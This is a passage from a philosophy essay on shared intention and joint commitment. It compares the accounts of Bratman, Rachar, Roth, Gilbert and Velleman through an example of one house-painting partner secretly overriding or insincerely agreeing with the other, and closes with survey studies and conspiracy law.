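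Premise 2 also assumes that people are consistent. Under Bratman's norms, Ana must rule out certain options if she is to be rational, but people often fail to rule out what they should. A man who has resolved to give up smoking may leave a packet in the drawer without quite deciding what it is for, and he has probably still made the resolution. Likewise, Ana might intend to respect Ben's choice and, in a weak moment, find herself wondering about the shed. A defender of the argument can reply that an intention which never excludes anything is not an intention. That is a good reply about someone who is always prepared to go around her partner, but it doesn't apply to a lapse. The premise is therefore true of rational people and settled attitudes, but false of some muddled people.

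Premise 3 raises a problem about detail. Bratman stresses that plans are normally partial. His plan to visit his sister, for example, leaves open how he will get from the airport to her house. Ana's commitment to Ben's plans may be partial too. Suppose he has bought cheap rollers and she would happily replace them overnight with better ones. Replacing them would bypass his plan, but neither of them thinks the other has to respect their choice of rollers. Their subplans don't need to mesh at that level of detail, so she may still have ruled out every way of bypassing his plans that sharing the intention requires her to rule out.

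This defence doesn't cover the yellow paint, since they expressly left the colour of the front to Ben. Ana can't put the colour below the required level by deciding privately that it is a detail. Still, the example shows how to repair the argument. Openness to sidestepping a partner's plans on some matter defeats a shared intention about that matter. If Ana is open to swapping the tins, she and Ben do not share an intention to paint the front in the colour he chooses. They may still share an intention to paint the house, because she has ruled out sidestepping his plans for the ladder, the scraping and the order of work. Her openness would defeat that intention too only if it extended to most of the job.

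### Conditional plans

Ana's plan to swap the tins only if Ben buys yellow is a conditional intention. Some philosophers think that shared intentions are made of conditional intentions, so their work applies both to her plan and to any intention she shares with Ben. Rachar (2023), in *Conditional Intentions and Shared Agency*, develops Velleman's proposal that two people can form a shared intention to go for a walk when one says "I'll go if you will" and the other says "Then I will too". Neither decides for the other, because each settles the matter only if the other does too.

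Two kinds of conditional intention sound alike. In an external one, the condition determines whether a person has the intention: *if C, I intend to act*. In an internal one, she already has the intention, and the condition is part of what she intends: *I intend to (act if C)*. Roth has argued that neither kind is adequate for partners. With external conditions, Ana intends to paint if Ben intends to, and he intends to if she does. It follows only that she intends to paint if she intends to paint, which leaves open whether she has that intention. With internal conditions, either partner can back out without going against the intention. If Ana drops her intention and tells Ben, he has no reason to keep his, so the condition on hers fails and she was never required to do anything.

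Rachar accepts Roth's argument against external conditions but defends internal ones. He adapts an example about a nurse who intends to change a patient's drip tomorrow if the patient is still alive. If she killed the patient, she would make this intention moot, since it could no longer apply, but she would not have carried it out. Rachar grants that mooting one's own intention is sometimes reasonable. Someone who intends to protest if there is another act of violence may also try to prevent the violence, because her intention is a precaution against something she doesn't want. But partners do not regard each other's intentions as misfortunes to prepare for. Rachar therefore requires partners' intentions to be non-precautionary, meaning that each partner is committed to not making the condition on their own intention fail.

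In his final version, each partner has an intention of the form "I intend that we do this, if you intend likewise". The word "likewise" makes the content impossible to write out in full, because what Ana intends depends on Ben's having an intention like hers, which depends on her having one like his, and so on. Velleman compares this with a notice in British books that forbids resale unless the seller imposes "a similar condition" on the buyer. Readers understand the notice even though they could never write it out in full. Rachar agrees with him that Ana and Ben need only have intentions that are complete and incomplete in the same respects.

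Since Ana's intention succeeds only if Ben's does, she has to support his intention and work out with him how to do the job. Rachar argues that bypassing him would be self-defeating, because it would signal that she has an unconditional intention that they paint and is using him to fulfil it. The condition on his intention would then fail, making it moot. He would probably drop it, and hers would become moot too.

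This reasoning is weaker against someone who sidesteps in secret. If Ana swaps the tins at night, Ben gets no signal and has no reason to withdraw. Rachar allows that someone who wrongly believes his partner has the matching intention may start doing what he takes to be his part, as Ben does. So the threat that Ben will withdraw doesn't restrain Ana. The only part of the argument that remains is that she lacks the intention on which Ben's depends.

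Now suppose it is still Thursday and Ana has only the conditional plan. Rachar follows Luca Ferrero in holding that a conditional intention makes demands on a person even before its condition comes true, because she must not make it impossible to act if it does. So Ana has to keep the shed key, find out who sells grey paint and perhaps buy some in advance. She is already organising her weekend around the possibility of overruling Ben. If she has merely not ruled out the swap, she is doing none of this. The difference between a conditional plan and mere openness is therefore practical, and Ben might find evidence of it, such as grey paint in her car.

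Her plan to swap the tins is also a precaution. She would much rather Ben chose grey himself, and she may argue for it on Thursday evening, openly and with good reasons. If she persuades him, she has no need to swap the tins and never goes around him. An observer would then see two partners who discussed a colour and used it.

On Rachar's account, it seems that Ana and Ben did not share an intention, at least about the colour. Ben intends that they paint the house with the front as he chooses, if Ana intends likewise. She intends that they paint it with the front as he chooses *unless he chooses yellow*. Her intention therefore doesn't meet his condition, even if he happens not to choose yellow. This verdict is harsh, given that nothing went wrong that weekend, but it is no harsher than the usual verdict on a man who would have stolen his friend's wallet if there had been any money in it.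 Rachar says he does not claim to have found the only structure that could constitute a shared intention, so a more lenient account remains possible.

### A partner's plans and one's own

Bratman and Rachar both explain why Ana must respect Ben's plans by pointing to something she intends. Roth thinks the connection between partners is more direct, and in a 2003 paper he called it practical intersubjectivity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this means that each partner treats the other's intentions and plans much as she treats her own, as rational constraints on what else she may intend. If Ana has decided to paint the back white, she can't consistently plan to buy only green paint for it. Ben's decision to paint the front yellow rules out her planning a grey front in a similar way.

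Bratman agrees that partners are under this constraint but explains it reductively. On his account, Ana has what the encyclopedia calls a bridge intention, an intention to act in accordance with Ben's intentions and plans and because of them. To be consistent with her own intention, she must give up the grey front, just as she had to leave the ladder where Ben needed it. Roth sympathises with the constraint but resists this explanation.

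The disagreement affects what is wrong with Ana's openness to sidestepping Ben's plans. For Bratman, those plans constrain her only through the bridge intention. If she has never had that intention, she can consistently keep the swap in mind, and she simply isn't Ben's partner as regards the colour. If Ben's plans constrain her directly, she might be a partner who is failing to respect them, much as someone who spends the rent money fails to respect her own plans. On that view the argument from openness would prove less than it is meant to, because Ana could fail in this way and still be Ben's partner. But it is hard to say why Ben's plans apply to her at all if she has never intended to follow them. The obvious answer is that she agreed he would choose the colour, but then her agreement explains what Roth's comparison with her own plans was meant to explain.

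Roth (2004), in *Shared Agency and Contralateral Commitments*, makes the stronger claim that people who act together must be able to act directly on each other's intentions, much as they do on their own. When Ana has decided on white for the back, she doesn't reconsider at the till. If she can act on Ben's decision in the same way, she can pick up yellow paint for him without first asking herself whether yellow is a good idea. Someone open to swapping the tins can't do this, because she treats his decision as information about what will happen unless she prevents it.

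But people sometimes sidestep their own plans and choices, so it isn't obvious that treating Ben's plans like her own would stop Ana from sidestepping them. Blomberg discusses Odysseus, who ties himself to the mast so that he cannot respond to the Sirens' song. Before he hears the song, Odysseus intends to sail past their island, and perhaps he still intends to while he struggles to get free. Blomberg nevertheless denies that the tying and the struggling form a single intentional action, because the earlier Odysseus has overpowered the later one. The case would be different if Odysseus had asked the sorceress Circe to threaten to burn down his home in Ithaca unless he resisted the song, because he would then have got past the island by choosing to resist.

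The same contrast applies between two people. If Ana threatens to leave unless Ben picks grey, she still depends on his choice, but she doesn't if she secretly swaps the tins. So a threat can be compatible with a shared intention about the colour, while a secret swap is not, even though Ben might mind the threat more.

### Partners and players

An open sidestepper follows Ben's plans as long as they suit her. That makes her look like a player in a Nash equilibrium, which the stranger on Fifth Avenue may be. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is optimal for that player, given the others' strategies. Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Collective Intentions and Team Agency*, object that Bratman's basic conditions may fail to distinguish partners from players in such an equilibrium. They use the game Hawk-Dove, in which two people come into conflict over something valuable. Playing dove means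 offering to share it and backing down from a fight, and playing hawk means demanding all of it. The first number in each cell of the payoff table is the first player's payoff.

| | Second plays dove | Second plays hawk |
|---|---|---|
| First plays dove | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| First plays hawk | 3, 0 | −5, −5 |

If everyone knows that people in the first player's position nearly always play hawk, the second player does best to play dove and get 0 instead of −5, and the first does best to play hawk and get 3 instead of 2. This is a Nash equilibrium, but it looks more like bullying than joint action. Yet each player may intend that the first play hawk and the second play dove, and believe that this will happen partly because the other intends it. Gold and Sugden think this appears to satisfy Bratman's requirement that each intend the joint activity partly because of the other's intention.

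Bratman answers that each partner must aim at the other's intention being effective, not merely take it into account. Gold and Sugden find this opaque. They concede that his further conditions on helping and mutual responsiveness would separate the cases, but complain that he states them informally and relies on our already knowing what cooperation is. I-intend-that-we-act conditions can do more to separate the cases than they allow. The hawk would be just as satisfied if the dove had overslept, because he has no interest in the dove's intention as such, whereas a partner who intends to act by way of the other's intention would not have got what she intended. The test is whether a person would accept the same result if the other's intention played no part in producing it, and the open sidestepper would.

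So is Ana just such a player? Suppose a grey front is worth 9 to her and a yellow one 6. If Ben catches her swapping the tins, he will walk out and she will get 0. Let d be the probability that he catches her. Leaving the tins alone is better for her when

9(1 − d) < 6, so d > 1/3.

If Ben marks his tins and checks them, d may be a half, and she will leave them alone, perhaps all summer, because that is her best strategy given how he behaves. An honest partner, who had ruled out the swap, would do the same without the calculation. If Ben stopped checking and d fell to a tenth, the swap would be worth 8.1, and only the honest partner would still leave the tins alone.

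In other respects Ana differs from the hawk. Rachar contrasts ordinary commodity traders, whose separate decisions produce a price that none of them aims at, with traders who make the same trades to fix the price. Unlike the ordinary traders, the price-fixers adjust to each other in pursuit of a common goal, are disposed to help each other, work out together how to reach the goal, and have a framework for bargaining when they disagree. Ana resembles a price-fixer for most of the weekend, since she wants the house painted, steadies Ben's ladder and discusses the order of work with him. She resembles an ordinary trader only over the colour, where she bargains but would not accept every result.

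If she does swap the tins, the comparison with an equilibrium fails. On the usual interpretation, players in a Nash equilibrium have true beliefs about what the others are doing. Ben has a false belief, and he would lock the shed if he knew about the swap. Unlike a player who keeps to an equilibrium, a secret sidestepper has to hide what she is doing, because her plan depends on her partner's mistake.

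### Asking what we should do

Gold and Sugden argue that an intention is collective because of the reasoning that produced it, and that philosophers have been looking for the difference elsewhere. Their example is the game Hi-Lo. Two players each choose "high" or "low" without communicating. They get 2 each if both choose high, 1 each if both choose low, and nothing if they choose differently. In one experiment they cite, 54 of 56 students chose high. That choice seems obvious, but it doesn't follow from standard game theory. I should choose high if I expect you to, and low if I expect you to choose low, and I can't work out which to expect just by assuming that we are both rational.

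The difficulty disappears if each player asks "What should *we* do?" instead of "What should *I* do?" We do best if we both choose high, so I should do my part and choose high. Gold and Sugden call this team reasoning. In its simplest form, it requires common knowledge that every member identifies with the group, in the sense of thinking of it as a single unit of agency; that everyone wants to achieve the group's objective as fully as possible; and that one particular combination of actions would do so best. Each member then concludes that she should do her part in that combination.

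The same behaviour can come from individual or team reasoning. Two players might both choose high because each thinks the other equally likely to choose either option, which makes high the better bet. They would then have no collective intention, although they would have one if they had reasoned as a team. The players in Hawk-Dove also have no collective intention, because the hawk reasons that 3 is more than 2, the dove reasons that 0 is more than −5, and neither considers what would be best for the two of them.

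On this proposal, Ana is reasoning as an individual when she asks whether she can get away with the swap, though this cannot be seen in her conduct. Gold and Sugden treat team reasoning as compatible with Bratman's theory. They suggest that his shared intentions commit people at a strategic level to working things out together, while team reasoning explains how they then choose particular actions. On this account, Ana's fault is strategic, because she has never fully committed herself to settling matters with Ben, even if she cooperates fully in choosing the brushes and the hours.

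Team reasoning also has difficulty ruling out sidestepping. Suppose Ana asks what they should do and concludes that grey would be better for both of them, since a yellow front would lower the value of the house that Ben hopes to keep. She might then think that her part is to swap the tins. Simple team reasoning doesn't support this conclusion, because it requires common knowledge that grey is best, and Ben prefers yellow. But she could still think of the two of them as a unit and of Ben as its malfunctioning part. Blomberg argues that people who think of themselves and their partners as parts of a single agent can rationally coerce one another without relying on any false assumption. He thinks the idea of a unit excludes such coercion only if the partners act as though pursuing the goal of a single *properly functioning* body. That seems right, so Ana could reason about what "we" should do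 and still sidestep Ben's plans.

Ben also needs some assurance that she reasons as a member of the team. Roth (2014), in *Team reasoning and shared intention*, argues that if team reasoning really differs from individual reasoning, people who use it must be entitled to expect others to use it too, without basing that expectation on evidence. Sugden's version of the theory is more modest. He compares adopting team reasoning to ratifying a treaty that takes effect only once enough other countries ratify it, and he allows repeated experience to supply the assurance. But Ben would have the same experience with a partner who is merely deterred from swapping the tins as with one who would never consider it. He learns more from the first time she could have swapped them without risk and didn't.

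### When both are open and both know it

Suppose Ben is as ready to swap Ana's tins as she is to swap his, and that both know this and don't mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Shared Agency* suggest that a manipulative motive may not compromise a shared activity if the other participants understand the motive and are willing to go ahead anyway. Similarly, Ana and Ben have in effect agreed that their subplans need not mesh on the colour, and have made it a contest, like the betting in poker. Each locks up the paint at night, and neither has a complaint if the other finds the key. They can still share an intention to paint the house, and their intentions match in the way Rachar requires, because each has the same exception.

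Partners must willingly accept, as well as know about, each other's openness to sidestepping their plans. If Ben has found the tins of grey paint in his partner's car and carries on only because he can't finish the job alone, he hasn't agreed to a contest over the colour. Willing acceptance would not be enough, though, if the openness extended to all their plans. The two gangsters who plan to put each other in the trunk know all about each other's plans, but those plans don't have to mesh on anything.

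### When sidestepping would protect the partner

Ana might be open to swapping the tins in only one situation, where she discovers on Friday night that the yellow paint contains something Ben is dangerously allergic to and can't reach him before he starts work. This openness hardly threatens their shared intention. Bratman points out that her intention includes Ben's participation, so consistency requires her to avoid whatever would stop him from playing his part, as a serious allergic reaction would. She would depart from one of his subplans to preserve the plan it served, and he presumably chose the paint assuming it was safe.

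It matters that Ben doesn't know about the danger. If he knew about the fumes, had bought a mask and preferred to take the risk, the swap would protect his health by overruling an informed decision. Ana's motive would be kind, but she would give his choice no more weight than she did when she just disliked yellow.

What Ana would do next also matters. Roth has suggested that each partner may have the authority to revise a shared intention alone when circumstances change, and that the others should then go along with the revision unless they think it is a mistake. Ben can't judge whether Ana has made a mistake if he believes the shop mixed the wrong colour. If she leaves a note on the tins, he can still drive back to the shop and ask for a yellow that won't make him ill.

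## Joint commitment and insincere agreement

Ana and Ben agreed that he would choose the colour of the front. For Bratman, such an agreement matters because of the intentions it leaves each partner with. Margaret Gilbert thinks the agreement can be enough by itself for a shared intention. On her account, people share an intention to do something if and only if they are jointly committed to intend, as a body, to do it. Neither partner needs a matching intention of his or her own. So if a partner says yes without meaning to do his share, it is much less obvious on her account than on Bratman's that he has no part in the shared intention.

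To intend something as a body is to emulate, as far as possible, a single person who intends it. According to a review of Gilbert's *Joint Commitment* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, "as a body" can also be read as "as a unit". The emulation covers what people say as well as what they do, so if a neighbour asks whether the house will be painted on Saturday, Ana and Ben should both say that it will.

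Two people create a joint commitment when each openly expresses readiness to join with the other in committing them both. The commitment exists once these expressions are common knowledge. "Shall we paint the house?" and "Sure" would be enough, but people can also commit jointly without an agreement. In one of Gilbert's examples, Isobel tells Jake and Kirsten to go to London together, and they exchange pleased glances and start working out the details. A person can cancel a personal decision alone, but Jake and Kirsten made their commitment together, so only the two of them together can cancel it unless they have some special understanding.

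### Three tests

Gilbert defends this account with three tests that she thinks any theory of shared intention should pass. One of these, the disjunction criterion, requires a theory to allow that people can share an intention even if none of them personally intends to carry it out. Ned and Olive plan to hike to the top of a hill. On the way up, Ned realises he can't manage it and decides to stop halfway, but he doesn't tell Olive yet. They meet Pam, who asks how far they intend to go, and Olive says they intend to reach the top. Gilbert thinks this is true, and that it would still be true if Olive had also secretly decided to stop halfway.

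Roth gives a reason to doubt the second version. Suppose I tell you that we intend to drive to Las Vegas, that my companion can't drive, and that I refuse to. I seem to be contradicting myself, which Roth explains by saying that "we intend" expresses my own commitment as well as ours. If he is right, Olive can't coherently tell Pam that they intend to reach the top when she herself has decided not to. Her answer sounds more like she is trying to keep up appearances in front of Ned.

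Gilbert's other argument for the criterion is independent of the hill example. Bratman has objected that an agreement can't by itself create a shared intention, because people can make a binding agreement without intending to keep it. Gilbert accepts that they can, but concludes that the agreement is enough for a shared intention anyway. She argues that as soon as two people have agreed to go to the library, either can truly say "we intend to go to the library", so they can share the intention whether or not they personally intend to go.

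Under the concurrence criterion, nobody can change, cancel or withdraw from a shared intention without the others' agreement. For example, if Queenie and Rom are walking to town to shop and she announces halfway there that she isn't going any further, Rom is likely to think that she can't just decide that, and to explain this by saying "We're on our way to the shops!" He would have reacted differently if she had asked whether he minded her stopping. Partners can also agree in advance, for example by deciding at the start that Queenie may stop whenever she likes.

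The obligation criterion is that each partner owes it to the others to act in a way that suits the shared intention. In another of Gilbert's examples, which Roth retells, Jack and Sue are walking together and he goes so fast that she can't keep up. This gives her the standing to complain. Gilbert takes from the philosopher Joel Feinberg the idea that to demand something in this sense is to demand it as one's own. Sue can demand that Jack slow down because, through their joint commitment, his keeping pace already belongs to the two of them. She would still have the standing to rebuke him if a rebuke would make him seriously ill, although she should then keep quiet.

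Personal intentions fail the last two tests. I can drop an intention whenever I like, and intending to do something doesn't mean I owe it to you. Gilbert concludes that no combination of personal intentions is enough to create a shared one.

### An objection about stability

Gilbert makes a related point with a story about Dee, who wants to buy human-like creatures to carry tables and play string quartets. The Bratman firm offers her creatures whose intentions each persist only if the others' do. Dee notices that if one creature loses interest, nothing in the design holds it to the plan, and the others' intentions will lapse too. The firm could add a moral sense, but it can't guarantee that a creature won't adopt Ayn Rand's ideas and leave when it feels like it. Dee instead buys the Gilbert firm's creatures, which understand that none of them can cancel a joint commitment alone and that any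 creature that breaks one is open to rebuke.

Bratman's planners are more steadfast than this objection suggests, since he thinks it irrational to reconsider a plan for no reason, and most partners have also made promises. A joint commitment can't physically stop anyone leaving either, and someone who doesn't mind being rebuked may leave anyway. But the objection shows a difference between the two accounts that matters for deception. Suppose Ben agrees to paint with Ana on Saturday, then changes his mind on Thursday without telling her. On Bratman's account, the shared intention has lost a basic element by Thursday night, but on Gilbert's it still exists, and Ben violates it if he stays home on Saturday.

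### If Ben was lying when he agreed

The implications of Gilbert's account are less clear if Ben was lying from the start. She writes that each person must openly express readiness, and that she means to imply that each "is indeed personally ready". A note cites her 1989 book for an argument that both the readiness and its expression are necessary. So a mere show of readiness does not create a joint commitment. The common knowledge requirement supports the same conclusion, because Ana can't know that Ben is ready if he isn't.

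But a person can be ready to be committed without intending to paint. Ben might willingly accept the agreement and everything it entails while privately planning to stay in bed, just as a tenant might sign a lease knowing that he will skip the last month's rent. On Gilbert's account, Ben and Ana are then jointly committed and share an intention to paint the house. He owes her his help, and she can demand it. She is also bound to him, since neither can cancel the commitment alone. This is uncomfortable for Ana, who owes a weekend's work to someone who never meant to turn up. Gilbert can soften this result because she holds that what a person owes under a joint commitment may differ from what that person ought to do all things considered.

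Alternatively, Ben may not even be ready to be committed. He says "Sure" as an actor might say it, to get the money for the paint. Then there is no joint commitment, and neither owes the other anything under one. Gilbert denies that a joint commitment consists of one personal commitment from each party, so Ana's sincerity alone doesn't create part of one. Ben has still wronged her, but she would be mistaken to complain that he had broken their joint commitment.

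It seems odd that Ben should owe Ana less because he lied more thoroughly. We could avoid this by saying that anyone who knowingly uses the words of agreement is thereby ready to be committed, whatever he privately thinks. Insincere agreements would then be binding, as most people think insincere promises are. But Gilbert's explicit requirement of real readiness would add very little.

On Bratman's view, neither liar is party to a shared intention. Bratman calls each partner's intention in favour of the joint activity "a basic element" of the shared intention, and Ben has no such intention. Although Bratman offers only sufficient conditions, his objection that agreements don't guarantee intentions makes sense only if he thinks that an agreement without them falls short of a shared intention.

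Ordinary speech gives each of them some support. If Ben changed his mind on Thursday, Ana might say, "We were going to paint the house, but he backed out without telling me." If he had been lying from the beginning, she would more naturally say, "I thought we were going to paint the house." The first remark fits Gilbert's view that a shared intention can outlast a partner's own intention. The second suggests that a shared intention can't begin without the partner's own, though Ana might also say it because she now sees that Ben wasn't ready to commit himself.

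Gilbert thinks that even a coerced agreement can create a shared intention. Suppose I threaten to blow up your house unless you agree to play tennis with me tomorrow, and you reply "Okay, let's do it!", sincerely intending to create the shared intention. On her view, we then share that intention and you owe me the game. You may still be right not to turn up, and I may be wrong to rebuke you, though I would have the standing to do so. By the same reasoning, if Ben gets Ana to agree by inventing a fine from the council, she is jointly committed with him because she really is ready to be. But someone who only pretends to agree while the threat lasts is not ready to be committed, so on this account she has no obligation to the bully.

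### Acting together without owing anything

Bratman doubts that partners necessarily owe each other anything. His examples include two people who meet by chance in the street, walk together for a few minutes and go their separate ways; an audience that breaks into applause after an outstanding performance; and two admirers of Ayn Rand who sing a duet after telling each other that there are "no obligations" to continue. He credits Daniel Markovits with comparing the singers' arrangement to American at-will employment, which either side may normally end at any time. He also cites cases of coercion and of people who carry out ethnic cleansing together.

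If one of these people left without warning, the others might well be surprised. But Bratman distinguishes upsetting an expectation from violating an entitlement. A master may insist that his slave can't stop work without permission, and one killer may say the same to another. Bratman calls some claims of this kind "bluff", a word he takes from Bernard Williams. Anyone who makes such a claim has to defend it with some principle about what people owe each other, and Bratman doesn't think a joint activity alone is enough.

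Gilbert replies that the singers have made a side agreement that lets each of them proceed as if they had no obligations, as Queenie may if she settles this with Rom before they set out. Gilbert also says that people who share an intention to do something evil do owe it to each other to perform their parts, but that this is not a moral requirement and, all things considered, they ought not to perform them.

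The reply about the singers is plausible because the singers discuss the matter. It can't easily be extended to the people who meet in the street, since they have made no such agreement. The reply about evil plans is harder to assess. If the killers' obligations carry no moral weight, Bratman may have little reason to deny them, and he and Gilbert might be talking about different things. But she also holds that the parties to a joint commitment ought to conform to it if all else is equal, and that each has a special standing to demand that the others conform. It is hard to believe that the master has even that standing in relation to the slave. Gilbert could agree if the slave has only pretended to be willing.

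### "I will if you will"

Velleman (1997), in *How To Share An Intention*, takes up Gilbert's early idea of a "pool of wills" and tries to show how two people could literally share one intention. He has to explain how they can settle together a matter that neither can settle alone. He starts from the observation that people can make decisions aloud. A lethargic man says from his armchair, "I'm going out for a walk." If he doesn't go, he will have said something false, and his dislike of that may be what gets him out of the chair. Velleman borrows from Searle the view that an intention is a representation that causes an action by representing itself as causing it. The man's statement fits this description, so Velleman counts it as an intention.

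Two people can produce such a statement between them:

1. Ana says "I'll paint if you will." She means "if you form the same intention", not "if you paint". Otherwise each might wait for the other to start.
2. Her statement is a conditional intention. Once she finds that Ben is willing too, she can keep it true only by painting.
3. Ben says "Then I will." His intention also depends on hers, and the word "then" shows that he regards her as having already met his condition.
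4. His statement meets her condition and also tells her so. Neither has any conditions left to wait for. Together the two statements imply that both will paint because of what they have said, and this prompts them both to do it.

Velleman compares this to a couple telling an anecdote that one starts and the other finishes. If Ana had instead said "I'm going to paint" and Ben had said "So am I," each would have settled only what he or she was going to do.

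If Ben is lying, the exchange fails at the third step. His words have the content of an intention but no tendency to make him paint, so on Velleman's view they are not an intention. Ana undertook to paint only if he was willing, so her condition has not been met, and she could stay at home on Saturday without having said anything false. But she doesn't know this. Velleman says that people in conversation tacitly assume they will understand and believe each other, and this assumption leads her to treat the condition as met. She starts scraping the walls, although Ben has not supplied his half of the shared intention.

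Velleman points out that an insincere "I promise," by contrast, is still a promise, because social convention makes it binding whatever its effect on the speaker. He adds in a note that a statement of intention can sometimes be a promise too. If "Then I will" is both, Ben has promised to paint, although he and Ana share no intention. This seems to describe Ana's predicament better than Gilbert's account does, because it explains why she is entitled to hold Ben to his word without requiring her to have shared an intention that he never had.

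Velleman's view also implies that a reluctant liar may form an intention without meaning to. Suppose Ben says "Then I will" with no thought of painting, but hates to be caught in a falsehood. His words may then tend to make him paint after all. Velleman admits that he can't say exactly how strong this tendency has to be.

Gilbert does not accept this as an account of joint commitment. She thinks some tentative wording in her early work misled readers, and denies that one person can create a joint commitment by offering a conditional personal commitment for another to complete. Roth objects instead that "I'll go for a walk, if you will" makes the walkers sound as if they were negotiating an end to hostilities. Some walks are like that, he says, but most are not. Ana might reasonably want such an exchange with a partner she distrusted, but it would not protect her if he lied.

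### What one partner owes the other

Roth accepts Gilbert's insight about Jack and Sue but prefers to speak of commitments instead of obligations. Jack has a commitment to himself to keep pace, because he intends that they walk together. He also has a commitment to Sue, which Roth calls contralateral because it runs from one participant to another. *Intuitions about joint commitment* draws a similar contrast, holding that any commitment that comes with an ordinary intention can only be a commitment to oneself.

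A contralateral commitment differs in two ways from the duty not to hit people. First, it puts Sue in a special position to tell Jack to slow down, since a passer-by who did so could be told to mind his own business. Second, her criticism is part of carrying out the walk, much as telling oneself that a screw belongs somewhere else is part of assembling a shelf. An onlooker who said the same about the screw would only be giving advice.

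Roth asks whether familiar moral principles could explain this. He adapts one from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon: without special justification, I may not get you to do something by leading you to expect that I will do something in return when I don't intend to. Ben breaks this rule when he says "Sure" to get Ana scraping. But the rule doesn't explain contralateral commitments, because anyone may criticise Ben for breaking it, and it doesn't forbid him to change his mind if he was sincere at first.

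Scanlon's account of promising comes closer. Roughly, if I knowingly give you the assurance you want that I will do something, I must do it unless you consent to my not doing it. Roth objects that friends often act together without wanting or giving any assurance. He also thinks something can still be wrong between partners after one consents to the other not doing their part. In a version of one of his examples, Ben insists on going out to buy special brushes. Ana knows that the shop is shut and that the special brushes wouldn't work as well as the ones they have, but she gives in, expecting him to learn from his mistake. She has released him from his part of the work, but his plan still conflicts with hers, and Roth thinks partners owe each other plans that fit together.

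Roth disagrees with Gilbert about leaving. He thinks a partner's authority to revise the plan unilaterally can extend to withdrawing from it, provided there is a reason, though it need not be as strong as a reason for breaking a promise. But if Ben gives up secretly, Ana cannot challenge his decision, just as he could not challenge a secret swap of the paint.

Roth's commitments don't obviously bind someone who was never a participant. He ties each person's part in a shared activity to an intention, so if Ben never meant to paint, he does not have the commitment to Ana that Jack has to Sue. Ben's treatment of Ana was still clearly wrong under the rule against manipulation. That rule also explains why her friends may criticise him. As outsiders, they could not do so if the only problem were a faltering partnership.

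### Leaving without permission

Gilbert and Bratman both rely on what seems natural to say about two people out walking. Bratman finds it "strained" to insist that people who meet by chance need permission to part, while Gilbert thinks that a man who suddenly walks away from his companion has made a kind of mistake. In *Normativity in joint action*, Gomez-Lavin and Rachar asked other people for their judgments about stories based on the philosophers' examples.

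In their first study, 153 American adults read about Will, whose car has broken down. Alexander either walks past, helps push for a few seconds, or offers to help and pushes for many minutes. In both versions where he helps, he leaves without a word. Participants rated Alexander's obligation to tell Will he was leaving, from 0 (no obligation) to 6 (total obligation). The median rating was 0 when he walked past, 4 when he helped briefly and 3.5 when he helped for longer. The three groups did not differ significantly on whether he was obliged to help at all. So the obligation to give notice seems to come from pushing the car together rather than from a general duty to stranded motorists.

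Gilbert requires more than notice. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar (2021), in *Why We Need a New Normativism about Collective Action*, tested the requirement of permission on 214 American adults, using four stories about two people walking along a street until one of them peels off. The medians, again on a scale from 0 to 6, were:

| Story | Were they acting together? | Does the one who leaves have to seek permission? |
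|---|---|---|
| No sign that they are together | 1 | 0 |
| Minimal signs, as in Bratman's example | 2.5 | 0 |
| They walk, chat and laugh together | 4 | 1 |
| They have exchanged promises | 4 | 3 |

A second study, of 192 people, used only the story with minimal signs. The median rating was 5 for an obligation to notify and 1 for an obligation to seek permission. People who answered the permission question first also rated the walkers lower for acting together (a median of 2 instead of 4). Gomez-Lavin and Rachar conclude that acting together involves an obligation to give notice, while the need for permission comes from promising. This is a further difficulty for Gilbert, because she explains promises as joint commitments too, and promising and acting together now seem to involve different obligations.

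The evidence is strongest for the minimal case. It is less clear for the walkers who chat and laugh, since the difference between their ratings for permission and those of the people who had promised was nearly, but not quite, significant. Gilbert could also reply that *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* (Gilbert, 2022) requires the others' concurrence for an "untimely exit". Two people who meet by chance and have no destination may have no set point before which leaving would be too early, unlike Queenie, who stops halfway to the shops.

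Löhr (2022) criticises the surveys in *Recent Experimental Philosophy on Joint Action*, and Gomez-Lavin and Rachar (2023) report his objections in *Response to Löhr*. He points out that the surveys asked whether the walker "should" notify but whether he "has to" seek permission, which sounds stricter. He also suggests that respondents may have been thinking of politeness, or only of moral obligations, which are not the kind Gilbert has in mind. He doubts that an obligation is genuine if a person can dissolve it just by saying he wants to go.

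Gomez-Lavin and Rachar ran a follow-up with 101 people that used "should" for permission, and still hold that the everyday view of acting together includes obligations, but not the ones Gilbert describes. They answer the point about moral obligations by noting that Gilbert's own argument relies on people recognising the non-moral kind in everyday stories, so it also fails if people can't. They also defend the obligation to notify as a real one, since a timely warning can sometimes fulfil a duty. Someone who abandons a partner on a ladder without telling her has plainly failed in some duty.

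The walkers and car-pushers in these stories may leave abruptly, but none of them only pretended to join in. The surveys therefore can't show whether people think someone who only pretends to join in is bound. They are relevant to Ned, who kept quiet after deciding to stop halfway. If partners owe each other notice, he should have told Olive once he decided, even if he didn't need her permission to stop.

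### Pretended agreement in law

In *Sears v. United States* (1965), a federal appeals court held that nobody can conspire with a government informer who secretly intends to frustrate the plan, because a conspiracy takes at least two people. If Ana and Ben plan a burglary and Ben is such an informer, Ana is not in a conspiracy unless a third person sincerely agrees to the plan. This is close to Bratman's verdict on the sham painter. Velleman would reach the same result, since Ben's "Then I will" has no tendency to make him commit the burglary. Gilbert's account would give the same result only if Ben was not ready to be committed, which is separate from whether he intended to carry out the burglary.

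The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code, a template for state criminal law, defines conspiracy differently. Under section 5.03, a person is guilty if they agree with someone else to commit a crime, with the purpose of promoting it. The definition applies to each defendant separately, so a court can convict Ana even though Ben was only pretending to agree. The rule resembles Searle's view that someone can have a we-intention without a real partner, but it doesn't imply that Ana and Ben shared an intention.

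*Yip Chiu-Cheung v. The Queen*, a 1994 Privy Council decision on appeal from Hong Kong, concerned a different kind of deceiver. An undercover American drugs officer had agreed with Yip to carry heroin from Hong Kong to Australia. The officer wanted to catch the traffickers, and the authorities knew of the plan, but he did intend to take the drugs out of Hong Kong. The trip never took place. Yip argued that he had no one to conspire with. The Privy Council upheld Yip's conviction because the officer had intended the act that constituted the crime, and the officer's good motive made no difference.

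This fits Bratman's view that partners need not share reasons. Like the Ben who paints in the hope of staying in the house, the officer concealed his purpose but intended the joint act. His plans and the traffickers' meshed as far as getting the heroin to Australia, but conflicted over what would happen to the traffickers. The informer in *Sears* had told a similar lie about whose side he was on, but he meant to stop the crime itself. The two decisions are therefore compatible, because the cases differ in what the deceiver intended to happen, not in how much he hid.

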